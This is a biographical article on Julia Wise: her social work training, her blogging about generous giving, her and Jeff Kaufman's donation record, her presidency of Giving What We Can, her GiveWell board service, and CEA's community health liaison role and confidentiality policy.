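# Julia Wise's career: social work, Giving Gladly, Giving What We Can and community health at the Centre for Effective Altruism

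## Social work, earning to give and the Giving Gladly blog

Julia Wise is an American who trained as a social worker and heads the Community Health team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). She is one of the people members of the effective altruism movement can contact about problems within it. She was known in the movement before she worked for it. In 2011 she began writing Giving Gladly, a blog about donating a large share of an ordinary income, and she and her husband, the programmer Jeff Kaufman, published what they earned and gave. She also led Giving What We Can from 2017 to 2020.

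Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to help others, and then act on them. In its early years, that mostly meant giving money to charities that fight disease and poverty in poor countries. Giving What We Can (GWWC), which began in Oxford in 2009, asks its members to pledge part of their income, usually at least 10%, to such charities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs conferences, supports local groups and hosts the EA Forum, a discussion site where Wise publishes much of her work.

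People in the movement distinguish two ways of doing good through a career. Direct work means doing good through the job itself, as a vaccine researcher or a charity manager does. Earning to give means choosing a better-paid job to donate more of the income. Wise spent her late twenties unsure which of the two she should do.

### Training and first jobs

Wise studied sociology at Bryn Mawr College, a women's college in Pennsylvania. In *Still donating half*, Wise (2024) recalled that her first job after college was low-wage administrative work at a charity. She then went to social work school, finishing in the spring of 2012.

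She wrote a good deal about the work on her personal blog at the time, in entries ending with *Benedicimus te* (2011). In the summer of 2011 she volunteered with refugees looking for jobs, including a gynaecologist who had practised for seventeen years and a man who had taught at a university in Angola. That autumn she began an internship on a locked ward of a psychiatric hospital, which she called "a strangely satisfying place to work" for anyone who likes people. After graduating she looked for jobs in psychiatric social work, and she stayed in the profession until CEA hired her in 2015.

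### The case for medical school

In 2011, aged 26 and halfway through her course, Wise asked readers of LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality, whether she should retrain as a psychiatrist. In *Career choice for a utilitarian giver* (Wise, 2011), she described herself as a utilitarian, someone who believes the right act is the one that does the most for everyone's wellbeing, counting each person equally.

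Wise argued from the premise that donations to the right charities save lives at a price one can estimate. She had no special gift for science or similar work, so she thought money was the best help she could offer. As a social worker she would never earn more than about $80,000 a year. An average psychiatrist would earn twice as much as a social worker over a lifetime, even after paying for medical school, so as a psychiatrist she could give about $2 million more, which she reckoned would save about 2,500 people. "No amount of inconvenience on my part compares with that many lives," she wrote. By this argument, she ought to retrain unless she was likely to fail at it.

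The calculation uses a cost of $800 per life saved. One commenter traced this figure to GiveWell, an organisation that researches how much good charities do per dollar, which had put the cost of averting a child's death through the vaccination charity VillageReach at about $545. Wise's figure was therefore cautious for the time, but it was still too optimistic. She has since called the 2,500 "pretty far wrong", and by the end of 2025 she was using a figure of about $3,000 to prevent a death from malaria, which means $2 million would save fewer than 700 people. The correction is large, but the argument still holds, because if nine unpleasant years are a small thing compared with 2,500 lives, they are also small compared with 700.

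Timing was a more serious difficulty. Wise expected to need a year of science courses, then medical school and a residency, nine years in all, plus a year to apply. She could start donating again in one year if she became a social worker, but in about twelve if she became a psychiatrist. Her earnings as a psychiatrist would overtake a social worker's only after about 18 years. All of the gain would therefore come in the second half of her career, and it depended on her still wanting to give the money away by then. When a commenter told her that the average person's determination would not last 18 years, she answered that hers had lasted since she was twelve.

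Other replies questioned the options she had set herself. One reader argued that influencing a single like-minded young person to become a psychiatrist and donate would do as much good as becoming one herself. Wise had reported that, apart from her husband, she had not managed to persuade anyone she knew to give. The same reader warned that people who take on unpleasant work for a good cause badly underestimate burnout. Another reader, who had worked in administration at social agencies, urged her to stay in social work because the profession was short of good people. Wise thought she could become a quite good social worker, though not a great one, and that her work would still matter less than her earnings.

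Wise stayed in social work anyway. In a May 2012 update, she explained that she had decided against medical school because she thought she would hate it. In *Snapshot of a career choice 10 years ago*, Wise (2021) recalled something less like a decision. She had discussed how she might get into medical school with an adviser from the project that later became the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. She then spent a few days in crisis, feeling that she was letting thousands of people die of malaria because she did not want to work hard. After that she stopped thinking about it all the time, and some weeks later she noticed that she had no real intention of changing course. She went on studying social work "with the belief that I was doing something seriously wrong".

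Wise found that she could not act on her own argument, though she never refuted it. She judged that guilt would not carry her through eight years of study and residency. In 2021 she thought the mistake had been in the list of options she considered. A few people, including Kaufman, had suggested in 2011 that she work on building the movement. This had not seemed realistic to her, since there was no existing project to join and she did not think of herself as an entrepreneur. When she turned the idea down, Kaufman wrote it up in the hope of interesting someone else. Looking back, she thought that she and the adviser should have taken the idea far more seriously. She also thought she had been too attached to having a normal paid job, when the couple could have lived on one income while she tried unpaid community work.

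This is hindsight, from after Wise had found a job that suited her, and she drew no clear lesson from it for other people. But it does show a gap in her original reasoning, because she had compared two salaries and neither was for the work she turned out to be best at.

### Whose earnings, whose giving

80,000 Hours uses the couple as an example of earning to give. Its *Which careers help the most people?* defines earning to give as working in a job that does neither much good nor any harm, earning more than one otherwise would have, and giving a large fraction of the extra to organisations one thinks are highly effective. Wise's own career does not meet this definition. She considered a better-paid path but decided against it, and she chose social work partly because she liked it.

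Kaufman's career does meet it, though accounts differ on how he got there. In the 80,000 Hours version he was a badly paid research technician who retrained as a software engineer and eventually joined Google. Wise has described him as going into programming straight from college, where he had studied computer science along with linguistics. In her donor profile, Bolder Giving's *Julia Wise and Jeff Kaufman*, she wrote that he raised his pay by changing companies twice within his field, which let them more than double their donations. On either telling he sought higher pay in order to give more. (80,000 Hours also discloses that the couple donated to it in 2012.)

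At Christmas 2008 Wise was earning about $21,000 and Kaufman about $65,000, and they resolved to give away all of her salary and half of his in the coming year, their first full year of giving. That came to $53,500 out of $86,000, or 62%, and would have left them $32,500 for living expenses and the tax on both salaries. They had forgotten about the tax, and they gave $27,809, or 32%, according to the running table Kaufman keeps online in *Donations*. Wise's 2024 account puts the plan at 50% and the year's income at $95,000, so the exact target is uncertain, but she also says they missed it because they forgot about the tax.

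Even in that plan, most of the money was Kaufman's. He also covered their living costs, which allowed her to give away nearly everything she earned.

Six years later, CBS News' *Family Gives Away Half Their Income To Help Others* reported that the couple had earned about $250,000 the year before and given away more than $128,000. These figures match those for 2014 in Kaufman's table. Their income had tripled since 2009. If they had still given 32% of it, they would have donated about $83,000, so the remaining $46,000 or so came from giving a larger share. They could give that much because they lived frugally. They did not own a car, seldom ate out, and in the early years each had a weekly allowance, at first $27, to cover clothes, phone, books and holidays.

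| Year | Income (US tax return) | Donations | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $86,000 | $27,809 | 32% |
| 2011 | $63,500 | $0 | 0% |
| 2012 | $102,000 | $49,934 | 49% |
| 2013 | $244,000 | $98,950 | 41% |
| 2014 | $256,000 | $128,556 | 50% |
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% |
| 2023 | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% |
| 2025 | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% |

The zero for 2011 seems inconsistent with Wise's LessWrong post from that year, which she began by stating that she gave all her income to international development. Later in the post she wrote of being able to "start donating again" in a year, so the opening line probably described her practice before school.

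It is also unclear when Wise and Kaufman began giving half. Kaufman (2026), in *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, says 2014. Wise has said they gave about 50% in every year after the one they took off while she was a student, which suggests 2012. She has also spoken of seven years of giving half up to early 2022, which suggests 2015. The 2012 and 2014 dates differ only over whether 41% in 2013 counts as half. The 2015 date does not fit the table, since they had already reached 50% in 2014.

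The donations in the table total about $2.41 million between 2003 and 2025, just under half of the income the couple reported from 2008 on. They gave almost three fifths of it from 2016 to 2021, when software salaries were rising fast. Wise wrote that at the peak in 2021, nearly all their income came from Kaufman's job.

The household earned to give through Kaufman, and Wise's main contribution to the total may well have been persuading him. When they met, he was frugal but inclined to save, and he took about a year to agree that they should donate a significant amount. 80,000 Hours argues that persuading two people to earn to give does about twice as much good as doing it yourself. By that reasoning, persuading one programmer was worth about as much as the medical degree she felt so guilty about. Nobody knows what he would have given without her.

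The couple changed where they gave as their ideas changed. They gave to Save the Children and Oxfam America until 2010, and from 2012 largely to charities that GiveWell recommended, above all the Against Malaria Foundation. They also gave CEA $111,000 in 2013 and 2014, before it hired Wise. In *2014 Donations*, Kaufman (2014) explained that they split that year's donations roughly evenly to balance helping people directly with spreading the idea that it is important to help them.

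They stopped earning to give in 2022, when Kaufman left Google for a nonprofit that works on detecting new pandemics and their income fell to about a fifth of its peak. They had pledged 30% to GWWC while aiming for 50%, and they planned to drop to 30% or even 10% for a while. GWWC agreed that this was in keeping with the pledge because they had exceeded it by so much. Then in November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which had been a large source of money for EA projects, collapsed. They kept giving half by drawing on savings. The 81% they gave in 2025 also came out of savings. Kaufman's reason was that very powerful AI was arriving quickly and that money spent early could do more to keep it from going badly.

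### Giving Gladly

In August 2011, Wise complained on her personal blog that there was little good advocacy for giving in general. She thought GWWC did it well, but that Bolder Giving, a site that collected donors' stories, had "rather a lot of millionaires and not a lot of ordinary people". She guessed that people avoid the subject because they fear what they might have to give up, they compare themselves with richer friends, and the serious givers they hear about seem "intense/kooky". On 3 November she announced a new blog to fill the gap. A biographical note in Lion's Roar gives its full title as *Giving Gladly: Altruism & The Good Life*.

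Giving gladly had not come naturally to Wise. Kaufman (2013), in *Sustained Committment to Giving*, reprinted a piece she had written about ten years earlier on whether to buy a milkshake. She reasoned that she would not buy it if she lived in Bolivia and the two or three dollars could help a little sister with school fees, so she gave the money to Save the Children at the end of the year. When a roommate proposed going to the ballet, she felt like yelling or crying, because the price of the ticket "isn't really mine". The problem with this reasoning is that it applies to every purchase. By 2011 she had solved this by setting a budget. Once she had decided which money she would give away and which she would not, she no longer had to weigh each purchase against a life.

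The blog's best-known post, *Cheerfully* (Wise, 2013), is about a case where a budget is not enough. Wise had given up something she had always wanted so that she could donate more. When someone warned her that this did not sound likely to make her happy, she replied, "My happiness is not the point." A few years later she was bitter about it. She and Kaufman then set aside enough money to make it possible, and her outlook changed at once. She concluded that people should test their limits and make changes that help others without too great a sacrifice, but "when you find that something is making you bitter, stop". The title comes from George Fox, the founder of the Quakers, who told his followers in 1658 to walk cheerfully over the world.

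Wise justified this permission on utilitarian grounds. She suspected that she would be more use to the world contented than as "a broken-down altruist", and if so, stopping does not leave the poor worse off. But this is a psychological claim, and her only evidence for it was her own case. The argument also does not cover a sacrifice that makes someone miserable but still does more good on balance, which is what she had feared medical school would be. In 2018 a commenter objected that constantly feeling they owed the world a great deal was a source of strength as well as a burden, and that giving up this feeling would seem like a betrayal. Others welcomed the post. The Life You Can Save's *Giving Cheerfully* commended her more moderate course and noted that she and Kaufman were still giving almost half their income. A GiveWell co-founder cited her on the organisation's blog in arguing that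 effective altruism is not about sacrifice.

In *It's OK to feed stray cats*, Wise (2020) approached the same problem from the opposite direction. She had put olive oil on a skinny foster cat's food and picked up broken glass beside a bike path, and doing so worried her slightly. She thought that people, especially women, hear far too many stories praising small kindnesses with small results. She suggested devoting a good chunk of one's money or time to big problems and choosing what to do with the rest by what is restorative, whether that is cake, sleep or helping with a neighbour's car. On this view, the small acts need no justification as altruism because they don't take time away from the big problems. Some commenters still judged the cats by their impact, and when one cited an estimate that free-ranging cats kill over a billion birds a year, Wise pointed out that hers had lived indoors.

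Journalists focused more on Wise's sacrifices than on her cheerfulness. The writer Larissa MacFarquhar profiled her in *Strangers Drowning*, a book about people with very demanding moral standards, and in The Guardian's *Extreme altruism* (2015), whose subtitle raised the question of whether one should care for strangers at the expense of one's family. MacFarquhar began with Wise's isolation: for years she had wondered whether she would ever meet anyone who thought as she did, and how likely it was that everyone else was wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer retold part of the profile for the World Economic Forum in *Why does extreme altruism make people feel uncomfortable?* (2016), where he asked whether we must keep giving until we are as poor as the people we help. A Vox podcast episode followed the couple's career choices and explored how hard it is in practice to follow the simple rule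 of finding the job that helps the most people.

CBS said the couple agreed their giving took a lot of sacrifice, but it quoted Wise on living below their means and the satisfaction of doing something more important than buying a big television. She had been making the same point in print for years. In *I got lucky*, a short piece for The Life You Can Save, she wrote that giving a lot "can be a lot of fun".

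By 2022 she was writing about money on a second blog, Otherwise, and copying the posts to the EA Forum. Her December 2024 post on still donating half is more open about luck and habit than Giving Gladly was. As a student she had worried that her commitments would leave no room for a personal life. "Fortunately or unfortunately, it turns out I wasn't that dedicated," she wrote. She had never worked long hours or moved to another city for a job, and she doubted that she and Kaufman would end up giving half if they first came across the idea in their late thirties. They gave half because they had started young, kept their spending low while their income rose, and made their decisions in public.

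A year later, Wise (2025) wrote *In a discouraging world, you can afford to change things* for people new to these ideas. She advised readers on a rich-country income to give deliberately, as a regular part of their budget, rather than on impulse. They could also set aside a separate budget for local causes they care about, as part of having a good life in their community, as long as they didn't confuse it with the money meant to change the world.

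## Joining the Centre for Effective Altruism and leading Giving What We Can

Wise left social work in 2015 to join CEA, the kind of existing project she had lacked in 2011. Her 2017 introduction for Giving What We Can mentions her earlier job in mental health and gives the year she moved, but not the month. Her first title at CEA is less certain. The Lion's Roar note calls her a communications researcher, but by February 2017 she was signing posts as Community Liaison, a contact person for problems in the movement.

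In June 2017 she became president of GWWC while keeping her liaison work. She and Kaufman had taken its pledge together five years earlier, and she remembered her relief at finding GWWC and meeting people who thought as she did.

### A programme inside a larger charity

Until 2016, GWWC was one of five largely autonomous teams under CEA, with its own management. That year William MacAskill, a philosopher who had co-founded GWWC, announced on the EA Forum that all the teams except 80,000 Hours would merge into a single organisation with himself as chief executive. The old arrangement had let each team try its own approach, and it had kept GWWC's message separate from the more controversial idea of earning to give. But outsiders had come to treat the teams as one organisation anyway, two teams were trying to support local groups, and decisions that affected everyone were slow.

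GWWC kept its name, website and pledge. Its executive director, Michelle Hutchinson, left to help set up a research institute at Oxford. MacAskill also wanted the merged CEA to focus less on donating as the way to do good and on global poverty as the cause, both of which GWWC had been built around.

The presidency was therefore a smaller post than the title suggests. Wise said it made her "the main person running this project". She named Toby Ord, GWWC's other co-founder, and Sam Deere as former presidents. Deere stayed on as technical director, one colleague handled marketing, another supported local groups, and a volunteer looked after the website.

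Her plans were modest too. She wanted to update the website, including its "How Rich Am I?" calculator, make it clearer that GWWC was open to any cause, and meet members at conferences. She also wanted people to consider the pledge carefully before taking it, in response to a real problem.

### The terms of the pledge

In January 2017 a blogger tried to write about the pledge, which GWWC now calls the 10% Pledge, and could not work out what it was. The blogger's post, *What is the Giving What We Can Pledge?* (2017), reported that a year of EA Forum posts had argued for and against the pledge without quoting it, all shortening it to "10% for life". Wise explained the terms a few weeks later in *Clarifying the Giving What We Can pledge* (Wise, 2017).

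Members promise to give at least 10% of what they earn, "for the rest of my life or until the day I retire", to the organisations that can use it most effectively to improve other people's lives. The recipient does not have to be a registered charity, so a lobbying group can qualify, and since 2014 it has not had to work on global poverty. Members decide for themselves which organisations are most effective, so it would be hard to show that anyone had broken this part of the pledge unless they admitted that they did not believe in what they were funding.

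Income normally means gross salary or wages. If that gives a strange result, as for a contractor with no salary, members can use whatever their government taxes as income. GWWC had previously insisted on income before tax, but it allowed some flexibility after talking to members.

A member who earns $60,000 before tax should give $6,000 a year, and a mortgage or student loan doesn't reduce the amount. (If she counted her take-home pay of $48,000 instead, she would give $4,800, which the new flexibility might allow.) If she then goes back to university for a year, with $20,000 to live on and $15,000 for tuition, she would give $200, because students, unemployed people and full-time parents give 1% of their spending money, which excludes tuition. If she then takes a job at a charity for $40,000, she should give $4,000. She gets no credit for the salary she gave up, even if the job does far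 more good than her donations. Her minimum for the three years is $10,200.

Members could give more in some years and less in others, for instance to save tax, but Wise did not want them to build up a "donation debt" over many years. Giving What We Can has since put more weight on the lifetime total. The first misconception listed in *5 things you've got wrong about the Giving What We Can Pledge* is that members must give 10% every year.

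The rules for retirement are a little odd. People who join while working complete the pledge when they retire, but those who join after retiring must give 10% of their spending money to remain members. One reader asked whether the 10% was a mistake, since the other rules about spending money all used 1%.

GWWC chose 10% because it is significant but within reach of most people in rich countries. The figure also has a precedent in Jewish and Christian tithing. It is a minimum, and about a sixth of members reported giving more in the previous year. Wise suggested that people who hoped to give more should still pledge a share they could manage in a wide range of circumstances.

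### How binding it is

Wise compared the pledge to marriage. People enter it with every intention of keeping it and plan their lives around it, knowing that a drastic change could force them to end it. She gave two acceptable reasons for withdrawing. One is hardship, when a member cannot give the promised amount and still keep a reasonable quality of life for themselves and their dependants. The other is a chance to do more good. In her example, a member who wants to found a nonprofit that will take all their money could withdraw if they had good reason to think it would do significantly more good than the donations, could not do both, and could not make up the missing donations within a couple of years.

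Convenience is not a good enough reason, and neither is the thought that life would be better with more money. This is stricter than the advice Wise gave on Giving Gladly, where she told readers to stop making a sacrifice if it was making them bitter. The two are compatible because the blog advice was about sacrifices beyond what most people would consider, whereas she expected most readers of her post on the pledge to be able to live with giving 10%. In early 2018, according to the Yale Daily News, she told Yale students that the movement had once pushed people to donate more and spend less, but had since realised that pushing too hard can put others off.

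A member who withdraws faces no penalty and can rejoin later. GWWC checks in with members every year and encourages them to record their donations, but otherwise trusts them to keep to the spirit of the pledge. Wise accepted that such a simple rule would not treat everyone fairly. A fairer one "would also end up reading like a tax code", and she thought it mattered more that people could explain the pledge in a sentence. But the one-sentence version had already confused people because it left out when they could stop.

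GWWC offered Try Giving to people who were unsure about the pledge, letting them choose what percentage to give and for how long. A commenter on Wise's post thought GWWC should promote this instead of running pledge drives. The commenter argued that if the pledge is as serious as a marriage, it is wrong to urge people, especially young people, to take it within a few weeks. The commenter thought that people suited to the pledge would take it in their own time after Try Giving, and that the rest would never make a promise they were going to break.

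This argument assumes that people who would have kept the pledge lose nothing by waiting. Wise's case for the pledge was that people mean to donate and never get around to it, so some of those who waited would presumably never pledge. She did not press this point, replying instead that the balance between excitement and careful thought was tricky and that "we've probably made mistakes here at times". Giving What We Can's *Our Mistakes*, last updated in July 2021, acknowledged more bluntly that GWWC had encouraged student groups to run drives in which some young people pledged without seriously considering it as a long-term commitment.

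GWWC does seem to have changed course. In the drive that ended in January 2017, 318 people took the full pledge and 114 chose Try Giving, a ratio of almost three to one. Giving What We Can's *January 2021 Newsletter* (2021) reports 1,008 and 779 for 2020. The comparison is rough because the first figures cover a single campaign and the second cover a whole year, and Wise was no longer in charge for nearly half of that year.

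### Research, growth and neglect

GWWC used to research charities and publish its own recommendations, but CEA ended this work before Wise became president. In the 2016 restructuring, MacAskill replaced GWWC's list with GiveWell's top charities, because two similar lists confused people and GWWC's relied heavily on GiveWell's research. The research team continued as an advisory service for wealthy donors. On 1 February 2017, CEA announced in *CEA update, February 2017* that this service was closing too. The advisers had directed less money than CEA expected, and they had found too little to add to the work of GiveWell and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker with close ties to GiveWell. CEA preferred to concentrate on EA Funds, a new platform where donors let specialists choose the grants. Wise introduced herself as president more than four months later.

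A year after the closure, the Yale Daily News article on her talk still described GWWC as an organisation that evaluates charities. It also said that members give their 10% to recommended charities, though the pledge as Wise explained it has never required this. GWWC has since returned to research of a different kind. *Why and how Giving What We Can evaluates evaluators* explained that before 2023 GWWC chose whose charity recommendations to follow partly by public reputation, and that it now wanted to examine the evaluators' work.

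Membership nearly doubled around the time of Wise's presidency. Giving What We Can (2017) had 2,629 members on 27 January 2017, five months before she introduced herself as president. Giving What We Can's *5,000 people have pledged to give at least 10%* (2020) announced that it had passed 5,000 on 27 September 2020, two months after she handed over the role. Membership grew by about 54 people a month between those dates. It had grown faster before then, having passed 1,000 only in 2015.

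It is hard to say how much Wise contributed to this growth. In *Giving What We Can is still growing*, a former employee noted that the number of new visitors to the website had fallen by only 15% since January 2017, although GWWC had published little new content. Many of these visitors came through search engines. The former employee also thought that general publicity for effective altruism might be bringing in members without specific promotion of GWWC. If so, some members were joining without staff effort, and the slower growth may reflect the additional members that more staff could have recruited.

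Giving What We Can later listed its neglect in these years among its mistakes. After the merger, CEA gave it relatively little staff time, and Wise, who was mainly responsible for it, already had a full-time job in community health. Members heard from Giving What We Can less often. The pledge signup form was broken for two weeks in 2017. When the platform for recording donations changed, members waited more than a year to log recurring gifts again. The calculator that Wise had planned to update in 2017 used increasingly old statistics until 2019.

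Most of this looks like a result of how CEA organised the work. MacAskill had expected a unified team to scale projects up and down more easily, and CEA scaled GWWC down. Wise did carry out the part of her plan that depended mostly on explaining things, and GWWC credits her 2017 post as one of its remedies for the confusion over the pledge.

### Handing over to Luke Freeman

Early in 2020, CEA began looking for someone else to lead GWWC. In the July announcement from Giving What We Can (2020), Wise wrote that she had been honoured to lead it but that, even with her colleagues' help, it needed "more time and attention" than she could offer. She would continue her community health work. Her explanation agrees with the later list of mistakes, and nothing suggests that she left for any other reason.

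Her successor, Luke Freeman, was an Australian with 15 years' experience in marketing and technology who had taken the pledge in 2016. Wise's first memory of him was from a workshop she ran on making local groups more welcoming. Most people had come to listen, but Freeman brought ideas his group in Sydney had already tried. CEA asked him to make GWWC more independent again, which reversed much of the 2016 merger. He rebuilt the website and began holding events for members, and by July 2021 GWWC was running separately from CEA with Freeman as executive director. It became a separate legal entity in 2024, passed 10,000 members in August 2025 and had about 11,500 in 2026.

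### GiveWell's board

Wise joined GiveWell's board the same year she joined CEA. *Minutes for the June 17, 2015 meeting of the Clear Fund* (2015) record that the directors of GiveWell, whose legal name is the Clear Fund, approved her that day. Tax filings on ProPublica list her as an unpaid board member.

GiveWell later cut the board from eight members to five. Two of the three departing directors worried that the smaller board would not be well placed to play a serious role in governing the organisation. Elie Hassenfeld replied in *Elie Hassenfeld Board Letter* that he understood the concern and agreed that the board's role was crucial. GiveWell's *Minutes for the April 30, 2019 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2019) list Wise among the five directors present. Hassenfeld and Holden Karnofsky, who had founded GiveWell, were two of the others, so if these five made up the whole remaining board,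 only three directors other than the founders were left to oversee them.

As president of GWWC, Wise led an organisation that sent donors to GiveWell's recommended charities while she also helped to govern GiveWell. MacAskill had announced GWWC's switch to GiveWell's list in 2016, before Wise became president.

In August 2023 GiveWell's *Resolution for Board Vote* (2023) made her vice chair in place of Karnofsky, who had left the board. She held the post for about a year at most. GiveWell's *Minutes for the August 28, 2024 Meeting of The Clear Fund* (2024) do not list her among the directors at the meeting, and by September GiveWell's *Former Members of the Board of Directors* included her. An older biography from the Centre for Effective Altruism mentions her seat on GiveWell's board, but her current one does not.

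## What a community liaison does

Throughout her time at Giving What We Can, Wise's main job was as community liaison at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). When CEA was looking for someone to join Wise and her colleague Sky Mayhew, it wrote in the job description that it wanted a person who could hear about problems from people in the movement and decide how to respond. The liaison would also advise CEA's own teams, local group organisers and the moderators of online spaces, and help conference attendees who had a panic attack or fell out with someone. Liaisons also had to watch for recurring problems and try to prevent them, for instance by running a workshop or writing a guide. Candidates needed empathy, but they also had to be able to set limits "fairly but firmly" with a person who had harmed someone else.

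### Contacting a liaison

Anyone in the movement can contact a liaison, as can groups and organisations. In *Contact people for the EA community* (2024), Wise and her fellow liaisons Catherine Low and Charlotte Darnell invited people to write if something had made them uncomfortable, they needed advice about a difficult situation, or they believed someone had behaved harmfully, for example by harassing or deceiving others.

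People can contact the liaisons without knowing what they want done, and the liaisons encourage them to report even small things. Wise and Low explained in an earlier version of *Contact people for the EA community* that if, for example, three people each have a bad experience with the same person, each case looks like a one-off unless somebody hears about all three. This is probably the best argument for having a central contact, since a friend or a group organiser might hear about only one case.

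People usually contact the liaisons through an online form, which they can fill in anonymously. They can also write to a particular liaison, and many events have a contact person they can speak to. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Contact our team* advises anyone who wants to stay anonymous to leave some way of replying, such as a throwaway email address. Otherwise the liaisons can't ask questions, and there may be little they can do.

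People can also ask that a particular liaison not see their message. According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Frequently Asked Questions*, liaisons try to hand over any complaint about a close friend, a housemate, a current or former partner, or someone who has funded them personally. If the complaint is about someone senior to them or a major funder of their work, they talk to CEA's leadership or lawyers about alternatives, such as paying for an outside opinion.

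### An invented case

Suppose Nadia has a one-to-one meeting at a CEA conference with Paul, who keeps commenting on her looks. Both are invented, but CEA describes every option below.

Nadia could go to the contact person at the conference, but she fills in the form that evening instead and gives a new email address. The liaison who replies first discusses confidentiality. Nadia doesn't want Paul to know that she complained. The liaison agrees not to tell him, but explains that because this happened at CEA's own event, she might have to share some information with others at CEA or its parent organisation. Nadia could have asked about this before giving any details.

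They then discuss what the liaison could do, which includes speaking to Paul about his behaviour, telling his local group organiser, or asking the admissions team not to admit him to future conferences. Any of these might lead Paul to guess who had complained. Nadia decides she wants nothing done unless somebody else reports him. In one of CEA's own fictionalised examples, a woman called Aisha makes the same choice after a man's comments strike her as sexist. Nobody else complains about him, so the liaisons never act.

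Two more people report Paul over the following year. The liaison asks Nadia again, and she still says no. But one of the others lets the liaison use her account, so the liaison can act on that and leave Nadia's out. The liaison contacts Paul, asks for his side of the story and tells him what he needs to change. If he changes it, the matter may end there. If the reports continue, CEA can stop admitting him to its programmes for a time, and the liaison can advise his local group on setting limits with him.

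The liaisons used to take on milder cases than this. In another of the 2024 examples, a man called Marc was upset by harsh criticism of his career choice, and a liaison emailed the critic, who replied with an apology. The current contact page gives examples of serious misconduct on a fellowship and repeated misconduct in a local group. CEA adds there that some older cases date from when the team handled more minor issues, and that it wouldn't necessarily take the same steps now.

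Exclusion from CEA's programmes is the main penalty the team can arrange within CEA, but a report can have consequences elsewhere. *For Group Organisers*, a Centre for Effective Altruism guide from about 2021, describes an "ask first" list that the team used to alert colleagues and other organisations when someone who had caused problems applied for an event, job or grant. For someone who hoped to work in the movement, such an alert could matter more than missing a conference.

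### How the job differs from others

Some people contact liaisons during a mental health crisis. Wise had worked with psychiatric patients before she joined CEA, but the team doesn't provide mental health services. A liaison can suggest how to find care or help the person's friends coordinate their support.

The liaisons are also not CEA's human resources department. If someone has a problem at work, they usually suggest going to the employer's HR staff, who have formal procedures and can discipline people. However, the team has given some smaller EA organisations HR-style support.

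Like investigators, liaisons ask questions, look for people who know the background and try to hear from both sides. But they can't make anyone answer, and they often need permission from the person who came to them before approaching anyone else. They may therefore have to decide what to do without knowing exactly what happened.

Liaisons have even less in common with the police, since they can help keep someone out of a conference but can't arrest them or protect people elsewhere. CEA suggests that victims of crime consider reporting it to the authorities, but acknowledges that some have understandable reasons not to. The team doesn't have the training or time to run restorative justice, which brings victims and offenders together to repair harm, so it refers people who want it elsewhere.

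Wise's social work licence could also cause confusion, since social workers have a legal duty to report certain kinds of abuse. The Centre for Effective Altruism used to state beside her name on its team page that she was not functioning as a social worker in her EA work. Her licence gave her no additional duty to report concerns unless someone specifically told her, "I'm telling you this because you're a social worker", and the concern was abuse or neglect of someone under 18, over 60 or with an intellectual disability.

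The earlier post by Wise and Low worded the exceptions slightly differently, including people aged exactly 60 and mentioning neglect only for children. Wise explained there that the duty came from the rules for social workers where she lived. The notice covered only this extra duty, so she could still act on a report of abuse under the team's ordinary rules about serious danger. CEA has since removed the notice from Wise's entry on the team page, but the same wording remained in its confidentiality policy in June 2026.

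In the same post, Wise described social work as a way of reducing future harm and connecting people with support, without focusing on blame or punishment. She said this was very much how she approached her work at CEA, although she wasn't acting as a social worker there.

### The limits of confidentiality

People who contact a liaison can choose how private they want the conversation to be. Some don't want even the other liaisons to know. Others are happy for the team to discuss the problem as long as the person they are complaining about doesn't find out. CEA promises to respect these wishes, with the exceptions given in its *Community health team confidentiality policy* (2024).

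The most obvious exception is serious danger. If someone tells a liaison that they plan to hurt another person, the team may warn the potential victim or notify the authorities. The team had done something like this once between 2015 and August 2024, when the policy took effect. Courts and regulators can also make CEA hand over information, and British safeguarding law may require it to report some concerns.

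Other exceptions arose because CEA was then part of a larger charity, Effective Ventures (EV). The liaisons might need to tell others at CEA or EV about misconduct at an EV event or office, or towards EV's staff or volunteers. They might also need to share a complaint about a possible crime or other serious misconduct by someone associated with EV or with effective altruism. This last exception is very broad, since almost everyone the liaisons hear about has some connection with effective altruism, and it means they can promise less confidentiality in some of the most serious cases.

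The team seems to share much less than the policy allows. Liaisons try to give EV's lawyers only an outline of a case, and the lawyers very rarely ask for identifying details. As far as CEA knew in 2024, EV had shared private information from the team for legal reasons only once, and everyone whose information it shared had consented. People worried about involving EV could first send a name to an assistant on the team, who would check whether that person worked at EV. They could add a few other names to hide which one they were interested in.

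CEA applies similar rules when people tell a liaison something unflattering about themselves. In one of its invented examples, Ben privately admits that he gave false information on a grant application to another organisation. The liaison talks to him about it but does nothing else. When Ben's coworker later reports the same thing, the team feels freer to act, for instance by keeping him out of conferences, because it now has another source. If a man admits to stealing from his housemate, the team would give the lawyers an outline without names, because theft is a crime, but would probably take no further steps unless it thought EV had to.

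Confidentiality can prevent a liaison from acting on an alarming report. Wise accepted this because she expected people to stop coming forward if the team overrode their wishes. After six years in the role, she counted about 135 situations in which someone had asked for confidentiality or implied that they expected it, and she knew of two in which she had broken it. CEA attributes some of the team's mistakes to not having explicitly asked people what they expected, which helps explain why the liaison in the invented case begins by asking.

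### From one contact person to a team

CEA dates the team's work from 2015, the year it hired Wise, but her role took time to become distinct. In a 2016 guide, she told group organisers they could contact any of four CEA staff about a difficult situation. She published the first version of the contact-person post on 12 January 2018.

Mayhew, who had experience in sign language interpreting and mentoring programmes, joined Wise part-time in January 2019 and full-time that May. *CEA's 2019 annual review appendix* reports that the two of them amounted to 1.7 full-time staff that year and responded to 63 community concerns, ranging from a request for help with a workshop on self-care to serious sexual harassment in a local group. They also dealt with 15 actual or possible media stories and other publicity problems, and helped decide who could attend EA Global, CEA's main conference. *Summary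 of Core Feedback Collected by CEA in Spring/Summer 2019* describes respondents as "uniformly positive" about CEA's community health work.

At the end of 2020, the former head of CEA's groups team was running community health while CEA looked for a permanent manager. Nicole Ross, who had worked at GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, later took the post. Low, a former high school teacher, moved over from the groups team in mid-2021 and took over much of Wise's work advising local groups. Mayhew went on extended leave.

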